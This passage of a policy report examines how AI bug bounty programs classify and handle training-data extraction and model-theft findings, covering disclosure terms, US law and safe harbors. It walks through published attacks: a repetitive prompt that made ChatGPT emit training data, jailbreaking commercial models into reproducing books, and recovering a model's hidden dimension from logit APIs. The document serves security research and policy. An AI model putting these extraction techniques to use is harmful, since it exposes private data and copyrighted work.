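This first axis favors Anthropic's side of the Fable 5 dispute, since a jailbreak scores low if weaker models can do the same thing. The axis is defensible, because an attacker gains little from a bypass that only reproduces what a free tool can do. But because it favors Anthropic, there is reason to involve outsiders in settling the final version, and Anthropic has asked for criticism.

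### Could a similar scale grade extraction?

The axes transfer fairly well if "capability" is taken to mean private information that the attacker couldn't get elsewhere. Suppose a researcher finds a meaningless phrase that makes a chatbot recite private letters, including the tenant's. The phrase works about once in ten attempts, and he has told only the vendor. The scores below are invented, on an assumed scale of 0 to 4 for each axis.

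| Axis | Adapted question | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How sensitive is the information, and could the attacker get it elsewhere? | 3 (unpublished letters about debts) |
| Breadth | How many people's records does the technique expose? | 3 (many tenants) |
| Ease of weaponization | How much skill and how many attempts does it take? | 3 (no skill, about ten attempts) |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker learn the phrase? | 0 (only the vendor knows) |

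The total is 9 out of 16. A vendor would have to choose its own cut-offs to convert that total into a level. It could then raise the level because the letters would remain in the model's weights even after the vendor blocked the phrase.

Such a scale would improve on a list of what is in scope, because it would distinguish a technique that exposes thousands of people from one that exposes a single letter. But it would keep some of the faults of Google's 2023 criteria. If the letters were already on a public website, the capability gain would be zero and scoring would stop, as it does for Log4Shell today. A careful researcher who demonstrated a method only on public text would also score zero, unless reviewers scored the data the method could reach instead of the data used in the demonstration.

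Partial model theft fits bounty criteria poorly because breadth means little when there is only one model to steal from, and a model's hidden dimension is mostly of interest to competitors.

If a vendor used the scale to set rewards, the discoverability axis would reward researchers for publishing a technique before reporting it. In the example, posting the phrase online would raise that axis from 0 to 4 and the total from 9 to 13. The increase makes sense for deciding how fast to respond, as Anthropic intends, because a public technique is more urgent.

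## Disclosure duties and legal protection

A researcher who enters a bounty program accepts limits on publication. In return, the company may pay for the finding and usually promises not to sue over the research. This works well enough for ordinary web flaws, but many programs exclude findings about model behavior. A researcher with an excluded finding is not paid and may be unable to tell whether the publication limits and the promise not to sue still apply.

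### When a researcher may publish

Companies differ mainly in who decides when the embargo ends:

| Program and date of terms | What a researcher needs before publishing | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty (November 2025) | Authorization from OpenAI's security team | OpenAI aims for 90 days from receiving the report |
| Anthropic public bounty (May 2026) | Written confirmation from Anthropic | None stated |
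| Anthropic jailbreak program (March 2026) | Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix | None stated |
| Google bounties, including AI (2024) | Reasonable notice, plus time for a fix if the researcher wants a reward | None stated |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty (April 2026) | Compliance with Microsoft's coordinated-disclosure policy | None on the bounty page |

OpenAI's 90-day disclosure period starts when it receives the report, whether or not it has a fix. That helps with memorized text, which is hard to fix. But 90 days is only a target, and the rules don't release the researcher from confidentiality if OpenAI misses it. Confidentiality has been a condition since the program began in April 2023, when Fortune listed it among the rules of engagement.

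Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But until it confirms in writing, researchers may not tell the public or any third party that the vulnerability exists. Read literally, "third party" includes the reviewers at an academic conference. It also includes a tenant whose letter Claude had recited, so a researcher who reported the problem couldn't warn her. Anthropic probably wasn't thinking of such a case. It lets researchers report similar vulnerabilities to other companies, which is useful because an extraction method that works on one language model may well work on another.

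The non-disclosure agreement in Anthropic's jailbreak program is much stricter. Participants may reveal that the program exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's consent to describe a jailbreak, even a resolved one, or to discuss the models and safeguards they tested. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely. An academic could therefore earn $35,000 but be unable to publish the findings if Anthropic withholds consent. Anthropic also has a public form, separate from the paid program, for reporting universal jailbreaks related to biological threats.

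In 2024, Google confirmed that its usual disclosure rules applied to generative AI. A researcher who publishes before Google has had time to fix the flaw loses the reward, but Google doesn't claim the right to block publication. It summarizes its position as "we buy bugs, not silence" and regularly comments on drafts that researchers choose to share.

Microsoft's Copilot bounty incorporates a separate coordinated-disclosure policy, rules of engagement and a legal safe harbor. Microsoft typically pays nothing for vulnerabilities already known to the wider security community, so a researcher who publishes before reporting a flaw could lose the bounty. A report excluded from the Copilot program may still qualify for payment under Microsoft's standard award policy.

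### Findings the bounty excludes

OpenAI's safe harbor covers the model issues that its bounty excludes, but it is unclear whether researchers who rely on that protection must also keep their findings confidential.

The confidentiality rule covers "vulnerability details", and OpenAI says model safety issues aren't discrete bugs. On that reading, someone who extracts the tenant's letter from ChatGPT doesn't have to keep the finding confidential. The stricter reading is that anyone who wants the safe harbor must follow the whole policy, including the confidentiality rule. It would then be unclear how a researcher could start the 90-day period, because OpenAI doesn't accept reports of model issues through Bugcrowd and submitting the feedback form might not start it. The most sensible course is probably to email the finding to OpenAI's disclosure address and ask for a publication date.

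An email announcing a planned publication date would need some care, because OpenAI denies safe harbor to people who use threats to get a response. Such an announcement is normal practice and isn't a threat in any ordinary sense, but a graduate student might still worry about the wording.

Anthropic's safe harbor is narrower than OpenAI's. It covers good-faith efforts to "research and disclose vulnerabilities" under its policy, and the public bounty puts model content out of scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025 and still on its website in 2026, also excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Neither document explicitly extends the protection to model research, as OpenAI does. Anthropic does invite the public to email it about jailbreaks, and suing someone who did so would look bad, but researchers would be relying on its judgment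 rather than an explicit promise.

Academics have another reason to hesitate. Anthropic presumes good faith if researchers test its systems for the "sole purpose" of finding vulnerabilities and reporting them to the company. Academics usually also want to publish a paper. Anthropic's support for publication suggests it wouldn't object to this, but it reserves the right to decide alone who acted in good faith.

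Researchers can also become bound by an embargo if they report an excluded finding through the wrong channel. HackerOne's approval rule applies even to rejected reports, and Anthropic tells bounty researchers to follow HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. Someone who submits the tenant's letter to the public bounty could therefore earn nothing and still need permission to publish. Emailing it to Anthropic instead would at least avoid HackerOne's rule.

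A researcher whose finding is excluded from a bounty program has no reward to lose by publishing, but may also have less legal protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes researchers who delay disclosure or tell only a few close contacts because they don't know what companies allow. The paper's evidence comes from informal discussions among AI researchers, so it can't show how common this is, but it suggests that excluding a finding can lead to silence as well as to early publication.

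### Measuring a leak without keeping the data

Research that measures how much a model leaks conflicts with OpenAI's rule that researchers must stop testing and delete any exposed data, and with Anthropic's ban on keeping data. Anthropic excuses only inadvertent access, not retention, and someone who designs prompts to extract private letters from Claude would struggle to argue that the access was inadvertent.

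A researcher would probably fail if they argued that these rules cover only databases and user accounts, not memorized text. OpenAI's rule refers to "data belonging to others", which easily fits the tenant's letter. Anthropic's covers information "stored on Anthropic's systems", which hold the weights containing the letter.

The effect on a study can be severe. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers to a certain kind of prompt contain private text. To estimate that rate to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a researcher would need about 9,500 answers:

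1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002² ≈ 9,500

About 95 of those answers would contain private text. A researcher who stops at the first one will have seen 100 answers on average. If it is the hundredth answer, the company learns that a leak exists, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.03% to 3.7%, or from one answer in 4,000 to one in 27.

Deleting the records also causes problems later, because reviewers can't check the examples and the researcher can't test whether the same records still leak after the company announces a fix. One compromise is to keep only a count of the records and a hash of each one, a short code computed from its text. The researcher could then recognize the tenant's letter if the model output it again, without having stored the letter. But a hash protects a phone number poorly, because anyone could hash every possible number and look for a match.

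The companies have good reason for these rules. Extracted medical records stored on a student's laptop could leak again, and a single example is enough to prove that most web flaws exist. For leakage studies, it would be better to give researchers written permission in advance, with a limit on the number of records and a date for destroying them. Anthropic invites researchers to ask whether planned work fits its guidelines, but neither its published rules nor OpenAI's describe such an arrangement.

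Partial model theft raises a smaller version of the problem. OpenAI's rule also protects its own confidential data, so a researcher who recovers a layer's weights would presumably have to delete them. But a researcher who learns the model's hidden dimension, which is a single number, could still remember it after deleting any record of it.

### What the terms of use add

Researchers are bound by a company's terms of service as well as its bounty policy. Longpre and colleagues found that, as of early 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the work that had exposed flaws in their models. The companies could close an account without giving a reason or allowing an appeal. They reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts over public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They described OpenAI's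 enforcement as often lax, so its terms probably deterred more people than the company punished.

Extraction studies are particularly likely to conflict with ordinary terms of service because they tend to need thousands of automated queries, and recovering a model's internal details looks a lot like reverse engineering. It therefore matters whether a bounty policy overrides those terms. OpenAI's bounty policy takes precedence over its other agreements where they conflict, which should help research that complies with the policy. GitHub offers a limited exemption from its site policies and expressly authorizes research under two US laws that companies might otherwise use against researchers. IBM (2025) also waives conflicting terms but excludes testing that exfiltrates data, which could rule out training-data extraction.

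Anthropic's published safe harbor promises only that the company won't take legal action. It includes no general waiver of the terms of service and no promise to keep the researcher's account open. For an academic who needs the account for every later project, losing it may be a more realistic danger than a lawsuit.

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI includes an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. Google says this lets academics, journalists and security researchers report vulnerabilities through its feedback buttons as well as its bounty site. The exception is useful to someone studying a flaw that the bounty program excludes, but it is less specific than a promise not to sue.

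### US hacking and copyright law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, allows both criminal charges and civil lawsuits over unauthorized access to a computer. In May 2022, the US Department of Justice directed prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, the research must aim to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", avoid harm to the public and serve mainly to improve security or safety.

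That definition makes vendors' classifications unexpectedly important. If OpenAI treats a recited letter as a model issue and not a security bug, a researcher can't be sure that extracting it counts as security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in January 2026 that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

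Another part of the policy probably protects most extraction research anyway. Under it, breaking a website's terms of service isn't enough by itself to justify federal charges. Prosecutors are supposed to concentrate on people who knowingly enter a computer, or part of one, that they have no authority to access, such as another user's email. Someone who types unusual prompts into their own ChatGPT account seems to be doing something very different.

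The policy has no effect on civil liability under the CFAA, according to a legal note on Mondaq, so a company can still sue. Longpre and colleagues give an example close to training-data extraction. When OpenAI asked a court to dismiss the *New York Times* lawsuit against it, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The *Times* was already suing OpenAI, so the case is weak evidence of how the company would treat an academic who reported a leak privately. But it shows that a company may describe prompting a model as hacking when that helps its legal argument.

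Copyright law poses a separate risk to researchers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A company might argue that this covers getting past a filter meant to stop a model from reproducing a novel. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and researchers have requested one for work on AI systems.

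The office rejected the request in October 2024. Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter concluded that the problems researchers described came from companies' control of their online platforms, not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She suggested legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, had supported one for AI. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted Perlmutter's recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

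The Copyright Office's denial of an exemption for AI security research didn't make that research illegal. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that an official at the office said the proposal was outside the scope of section 1201 and that the rejection wasn't a judgment on the research. Perlmutter's reasoning is mildly reassuring because it suggests that section 1201 isn't the main obstacle. But researchers still lack an exemption to cite if a company disagrees, and the next regular rulemaking isn't due until 2027. An exemption also wouldn't have stopped a company from closing researchers' accounts.

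### Longpre and colleagues' proposed safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to make two voluntary promises, the first of which is a legal safe harbor. A company would waive claims under the DMCA, treat good-faith research as authorized under the CFAA, and lift any terms of use that would prevent such research. If someone else took legal action against the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

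The second promise is a technical safe harbor, which protects researchers' accounts. The company would try not to penalize researchers who follow its rules, and would provide an appeal if it suspended an account by mistake. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, so that companies couldn't choose only the ones they liked. Both promises would cover research on any undesirable model behavior, including the kinds that bounty programs exclude.

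Under the model rules, researchers would keep a vulnerability confidential if publishing it would break the law. Otherwise, they would keep it confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days from the report. An agreed period is better for researchers than OpenAI's target because it ends whether or not the company replies.

One objection is that attackers would pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on conduct, which a company or court could examine afterward, and that anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. This works well for lawsuits, which happen months later, but less well for account suspensions. A company has to decide quickly whether to block thousands of strange queries, and a model thief's traffic may look much like an academic's. For extraction studies, approval in advance would work better than an appeal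 after a suspension, but it would slow the research down. Longpre and colleagues also concede that a company could still choose too few partners or leave out its critics.

A company's promise would also give a researcher little protection if the tenant sued them for publishing her letter, and it can't prevent criminal charges. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments deal with criminal liability separately. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) makes a related case to policymakers, noting that Congress encourages protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

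It is also hard to say how much research the fear of reprisals prevents. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre mentioned researchers' worries about losing accounts and perhaps future jobs at the companies they test. These fears are plausible, but the discussions behind the paper left out people who had given up on such research, so they could have missed the strongest deterrent effects. They may also have overrepresented researchers with a grievance.

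The proposal also has a weakness specifically for training-data extraction, because its model rules still require testers to stop and delete the data once a vulnerability exposes other people's data. A company could adopt the entire proposal and still prohibit the 9,500-answer study described above. The researchers presumably kept the rule because companies already use it and it protects third parties, but measuring memorization would require an exception.

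Longpre and colleagues followed this in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, on how outsiders should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. HackerOne cites it among the recommendations for extending safe harbor to AI research. A shared disclosure process would be particularly useful for extraction methods that affect several companies' models. Anthropic's 2025 disclosure policy asks researchers to report separately to each affected company, which could leave researchers with several embargoes ending on different dates.

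### Adoption since 2024

OpenAI widened its safe harbor to cover academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of a 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues. This is good evidence that the proposal changed at least one company's rules, although the researchers thought the scope of the protection remained somewhat ambiguous. Stanford HAI noted in a brief on the paper that none of the seven developers the researchers assessed offered comprehensive protection at the time.

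The broadest response came from the bounty platform HackerOne, which introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research on January 20, 2026 that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* protects good-faith testing for an "unintended outcome" as well as for a flaw or vulnerability. That wording would cover a model reciting a letter from its training data, even if the company didn't consider it a security bug. A company that adopts the statement promises not to sue over such testing, even if the researcher bypasses technical protections, and grants a limited exemption from its terms of service.

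The statement gives researchers less assurance about what they may extract. Its examples of conduct that may fall outside good faith include "unnecessary damage to systems or exfiltration of sensitive data". If "unnecessary" applies to exfiltration as well as damage, researchers could justify collecting the private records their study needs. Extracting any private records is risky if the word applies only to damage. HackerOne tells researchers to ask the company before doing anything they are unsure is allowed.

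Research on model theft is better protected. HackerOne also lists as doubtful conduct reverse engineering, training or duplicating an AI system "to create a competing product or service". An academic who recovers a model's hidden dimension for a paper isn't building a competing product, and neither is one who trains a small copy to show that copying is possible. A startup that trained such a copy and sold it would clearly lose protection.

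HackerOne also recommends that a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and should not withdraw protection retroactively. Anthropic's "sole determination" clause contradicts the first recommendation. HackerOne argues that authorizing research in advance benefits companies too, because it may help distinguish the research from a data breach that privacy law requires them to report.

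There is little evidence so far that AI developers have adopted the new safe harbor. CyberScoop's article on the launch names no adopters. HackerOne's records show that Anthropic's old disclosure program, which closed in May 2026, had adopted HackerOne's older safe harbor for ordinary security research, but the field for AI research is blank. Both fields are blank for the current bounty. A blank field may only mean that nobody filled it in, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic refused.

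An informal count in pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found even the older safe harbor in only 171 of 590 programs (29%) in May 2026. Some of the others, like Anthropic's bounty, have their own safe harbor wording. Adoption of the AI version could well be slower, because companies have to choose it, whereas HackerOne turns on the older one by default for new programs.

Adopting either version does not change a program's scope, so a company could promise not to sue over a training-data extraction study and still pay nothing for the result.

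## How actual extraction and theft findings were classified and disclosed

Researchers often have to guess how a vendor will classify a finding, even after reading its rules. The table below applies the rules of Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to six findings. "Stated" means that the company names the finding in its rules or plainly includes it. "Inferred" means that a more general rule seems to determine the classification, and "unclear" means that a reviewer could reasonably decide either way. The dates show which version of the rules was applied. OpenAI's entries dated March 2026 refer to its safety bounty, which opened that month, and its other entries refer to its security bounty. Google's October 2025 entries are based on press accounts such as SecurityWeek's.

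| Finding | Google | OpenAI | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private personal data from training | In scope (stated, March 2025); unclear (October 2025) | Out (inferred, November 2025); case by case (unclear, March 2026) | Important if confidential (stated, November 2024) | Out (inferred, May 2026) |
| A public or copyrighted book | Out (stated, March 2025) | Out (inferred, November 2025) | Low (inferred, November 2024) | Out (inferred, May 2026) |
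| One layer or an internal dimension | Unclear (March 2025); out (inferred, October 2025) | Possible reward for a paper on weights (stated, November 2025); bounty unclear (March 2026) | In scope, severity unclear (inferred, November 2024) | Unclear (May 2026) |
| A functional copy | Out (stated, March 2025) | Out (inferred, March 2026) | Critical if the model is confidential (stated, November 2024) | Out (inferred, May 2026) |
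| Leaked reasoning text | Unclear (October 2025) | In scope (stated, March 2026) | Unclear (November 2024) | Out (inferred, May 2026) |
| Weights from a misconfigured server | In scope (stated, October 2025) | In scope (inferred, November 2025) | In scope as ordinary information disclosure (stated, November 2024) | In scope (inferred, May 2026) |

All four companies would probably accept a report of model weights left on a badly secured server, and none would be likely to pay for the text of a book extracted from a model. They disagree most about functional copies of a model, and only OpenAI mentions leaked reasoning. None of the four makes clear how it would treat a report from a researcher who had worked out a model's hidden dimension.

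The published cases below fall into the first four rows. This is partly expected, because a company can quietly fix a misconfigured server and pay the finder, who then has little reason to write a paper about it.

### Personal data from ChatGPT

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that a simple repetitive prompt made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce training text 150 times as often as usual. The researchers recovered more than ten thousand passages for about $200. Their account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Extracting GPT's Training Data* (2023), says the output often included real contact details, such as an email address and phone number. They discovered the flaw on July 11, told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, after a 90-day wait. Their disclosure statement mentions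 no reward. OpenAI blocked the prompt, and 404 Media couldn't get it to work (*Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*), but The Decoder still could through Microsoft's Azure cloud (*Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*). OpenAI had blocked one way of extracting the memorized text without removing the text itself, a distinction the researchers make in Security Affairs' *Researchers devised an attack technique to extract ChatGPT training data*.

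It is unclear how a bounty program should have classified the training data extracted from ChatGPT. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers checked ChatGPT's output against nine terabytes of text that others had collected from the web. Every passage they confirmed was therefore already public, and a company that pays only for non-public data could have rejected them all.

A triage engineer who tried a few ordinary prompts would also have seen nothing wrong. Even under standard attacks, ChatGPT had looked about 50 times as private as any earlier model. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' post, explains that the training that turned the model into a chatbot had hidden the memorization.

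The Decoder's test on Azure shows a problem with reporting a model flaw to only one company. OpenAI had blocked the prompt in its own product, but Microsoft also sold access to the same family of models. Microsoft's current Copilot rules refer researchers who find flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, which wouldn't help much if OpenAI's fix didn't reach Microsoft's customers.

### Books from four commercial models

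Books extracted from models are easier to classify because nearly every rule excludes them. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether commercial models would reproduce whole books despite their safeguards. Cooper's earlier study of *Harry Potter* used Llama 3.1 70B, which researchers can run without the filters that companies put around commercial services.

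The researchers gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers randomly varied the request until one version worked, up to 10,000 attempts. They continued only if the model reproduced at least 60% of the next passage in one unbroken stretch. They then kept asking for more until the model refused, reached the end or used up the query budget.

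They scored the result by comparing it with the real book and counting only long stretches that matched almost word for word. For *Harry Potter*, the best run for each model gave these results:

| Model | Attempts needed to get past safeguards | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
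| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These are single runs with different settings, and the researchers warn against using them to compare the models' overall risk. GPT-4.1 scored low mostly because it refused to continue after the first chapter, so its score is weak evidence of how much of the book it had memorized. *Harry Potter* was also unusually easy to extract. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books, most of them chosen because Llama had memorized them heavily, and most runs recovered 10% or less. Claude produced nearly all of four books, two copyrighted and two in the public domain.

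Ahmed and colleagues realized in August 2025 that the method worked. On September 9, they told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI that they intended to publish after 90 days. They report acknowledgments from all but xAI. On November 29, they noticed that Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. Companies routinely retire old models, and the researchers don't claim that their report was the reason. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems. They published in January 2026.

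The researchers' disclosure statement mentions no reward, and the rules of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made one unlikely. They reported the finding anyway and waited the full 90 days. This is decent evidence that some academics will report privately even when no bounty covers what they found.

The researchers took their 90-day waiting period from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software and publishes them after a deadline it sets for the vendor. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty rules require the company's permission to publish, so a researcher who followed Project Zero's practice and published on day 91 without it could break either company's rules.

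Warning the vendor has a different effect when the extracted text is a copyrighted book, because good evidence of extraction could be very valuable to the book's author. Ahmed and colleagues describe two US court decisions that found that training a model can be fair use, but in both cases the judge noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the model could output substantial copies of their work. A German court has ruled that a model's output and the memorized text inside the model can both infringe copyright, though that ruling was under appeal when the paper appeared.

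A 90-day warning gives a company time to stop its model from reproducing a book before the book's author learns that it can. The researchers notified the four providers, and their disclosure statement doesn't mention authors or publishers. This is normal in security research, where only the vendor can fix the flaw, but here the vendor is also the likely defendant. Courts may care whether a plain request was enough to extract the text or a jailbreak was needed, and a company could change that during the waiting period by making the model refuse plain requests.

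None of this means the researchers should have skipped the warning, since they still published their results, and a company can't easily undo a dated record of what its model produced. They released full comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, both in the public domain, so readers could check the method without getting a pirated novel.

### One layer of OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues thought of their attack on the last layer of a language model in 2020, but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial services. They had a working version in November. In December they notified every service they knew was vulnerable, and several others in case a variant of the attack worked on them. Google had published its criteria for model theft two months earlier.

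The attack relied on two API features. One let customers raise or lower the score of a chosen token, and the other showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Together they let an attacker reconstruct all the scores and use them to recover the model's hidden dimension and last layer. Anthropic didn't offer the score adjustment, so its API wasn't vulnerable.

OpenAI gave the team permission to attack five of its models, with these results:

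| Model | Hidden dimension | Queries to find it | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

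OpenAI confirmed that the dimensions Carlini and colleagues found for all five models were exactly right. The researchers also recovered the last layer of ada and babbage, then deleted the data. To protect the weights, they didn't carry out the full attack on the other three models. They agreed to OpenAI's request not to publish the dimensions of the GPT-3.5 models.

OpenAI's advance permission mattered because an outsider who sent tens of millions of odd queries without it could easily have lost their account. One of the 14 authors worked at OpenAI, which may have helped the team get permission, and a graduate student with no contacts there might have been refused. Nine of the other authors worked at Google DeepMind, but OpenAI's models were the only commercial ones the team could get advance permission to query.

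Google changed its API after the 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited requests that combined the two features. By the researchers' estimate, this made the attack about ten times more expensive, but it was still possible. Removing the score adjustment would have stopped the attack more thoroughly, but customers use that feature for legitimate purposes, such as controlling what a model writes. The team published later in March.

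The companies handled this almost entirely as they would an ordinary security bug. The researchers reported a specific weakness, OpenAI verified it, and the companies shipped a fix before publication. The researchers' account doesn't mention a bounty, though Google's employees presumably couldn't have claimed one from Google anyway. The case is still a good argument for covering partial theft, because it shows that a vendor can check such a report and act on it within about three months.

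It also shows a weakness in any rule that requires exactness. The researchers tested their method on GPT-2 Small, an open model with a hidden dimension of 768, and got 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. A reviewer who compared that answer with the design documents would have marked it wrong. A vendor could also mislead an attacker on purpose. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions by adding noise to its last layer. A researcher who encountered this defense would submit the false number in good faith and get no reward.

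### A second team and the withheld number

While OpenAI and Google were working on their fixes, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) at the University of Southern California were studying the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of output probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo between February 1 and 19, 2024. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published that March, estimated the model's hidden dimension at about 4,096. OpenAI had just asked Carlini's team to keep the same kind of figure confidential.

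The measurements pointed to a dimension between 4,600 and 4,650, but the team estimated 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty data can only make the dimension look larger. About 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference. From the dimension, the team also guessed that the model used roughly 7 billion parameters at a time. They had no confirmation from OpenAI, and they tested a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo than Carlini's team had. The published estimate may therefore be wrong, or may differ from the numbers OpenAI wanted to protect.

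The paper doesn't mention any warning to OpenAI, though Finlayson and colleagues may have given one. They had a reason to think it unnecessary, since they prefer to see the leak as a feature that vendors might keep because it lets customers check what they are paying for.

Their argument depends on the fact that a model's last layer confines its scores to a flat surface. A customer who has mapped the surface can check later whether the model's scores still lie on it. If the scores for a prompt have changed but the surface hasn't, the vendor has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the surface has changed too, the vendor has probably retrained the whole model.

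An auditor could use the same test to catch a company that sells someone else's open model as its own. In principle, it would also catch someone selling access to stolen weights, although slight retraining might defeat it. It wouldn't detect a functional copy, because such a copy has its own last layer.

The team also argued that the harm to vendors is small, because knowing the hidden dimension doesn't give a competitor the rest of the model or improve the competitor's own product. This seems right for the dimension by itself. Carlini's team agreed that learning one layer had no immediate practical consequences, but worried more about what extending the attack might lead to.

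Finlayson and colleagues were also skeptical of the fix. They estimated that mapping the surface of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $16,000 if the API showed no probabilities, compared with roughly $500 to $2,700 if it did. But an attacker has to pay for the map only once and can share it. Such a model has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so reading a full set of scores at five per request takes 20,000 requests. With the map, any new set is a weighted sum of 4,096 known ones, so 4,096 scores are enough to work out the rest:

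4,096 / 5 ≈ 820 requests

Carlini's team and Finlayson's team studied the same weakness in the same company's API during the same months. Carlini's team warned the vendors and withheld a number when asked, while Finlayson's team published an estimate and mentions no warning. The same bounty rules applied to both teams, so bounty coverage can't explain the difference. A better explanation is that they disagreed about whether the leak was a problem. Their jobs may also have mattered, because most of Carlini's team worked for a company with a vulnerable product.

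Finlayson's team might have reported privately if OpenAI had offered a clear reward for reports of partial model theft. But it isn't obvious that they would have, because people who think a leak is good for the public would be taking money to help close it.

### Functional copies as breaches of terms

Functional copying doesn't fit this pattern of report, delay and fix. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) covers the theft of commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that software can compare. The researchers thank three colleagues for guidance on the ethics of model stealing and acknowledge support from Microsoft through a research program on foundation models. Microsoft thus helped pay for research into a kind of copying that it rates Critical in its own severity classification when the model is confidential.

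In 2026, AI vendors alleged that outsiders had run campaigns to copy their models' behavior. The vendors treated these campaigns as breaches of their terms of use, not as reportable bugs. That makes sense because bug reports come from people who want the company to know about a flaw, while copiers want to go unnoticed. The company usually has to detect the copying in its own traffic, and can then close accounts or limit access.

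These allegations are also harder to assess than the academic findings. Carlini's team could ask OpenAI to confirm a number, and anyone can compare the released text of *Frankenstein* with the original. The vendor holds the account records for a copying campaign, so outsiders mostly have to trust its description of them. The vendor may well be right, but it has a commercial interest in accusing a competitor.

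If the allegations are true, the economics of copying a model have changed since March 2024, when Carlini and colleagues wrote that stealing or distilling one generally wouldn't be cheaper than training one's own. They left open whether exact methods like theirs threatened vendors more than ordinary distillation. Distillation seems the more urgent worry for a vendor in 2026, since nobody in these cases recovered more than one layer of a large commercial model.

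Microsoft's Critical rating for functional copies of a model seems hard to apply unless the researcher gets permission first, because the queries would look much like those of a competitor trying to copy the model.

### Who warned the vendors, and who is missing

Three of the four papers on language models describe warning the vendors and waiting 90 days, but their teams overlapped. Eight of the ten people who wrote the 2023 ChatGPT paper also worked on the attack on OpenAI's last layer, and Cooper worked on both and on the paper about books. Finlayson's paper, the only one that mentions no warning, shares no authors with the others. The 90-day waits may therefore reflect the habits of one group of researchers more than those of academics in general. The group also had unusually good contacts. Eric Wallace, for example, was at Berkeley when he worked on the ChatGPT paper and at OpenAI by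 the time of the last-layer paper.

Delaying publication didn't keep either flaw entirely secret. In early August 2023, before Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI, several people had independently found the underlying behavior and at least one had posted about it online, though they hadn't realized that the strange output was training data. Finlayson's team found the last-layer weakness while Carlini and colleagues were waiting to publish it. Carlini and colleagues cite this second discovery as a reason to publish, arguing that malicious people could probably find the same flaw.

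The people who noticed ChatGPT's odd output in August 2023 must have thought the chatbot was producing nonsense. OpenAI's security bounty treats hallucinations as out of scope, so even someone who had read the rules would have had little reason to file a report. A category for training-data extraction, with a short explanation of how to recognize it, might have prompted one of them to check. This is speculation, but it suggests that a bounty's scope could affect what people notice as well as where they report it.

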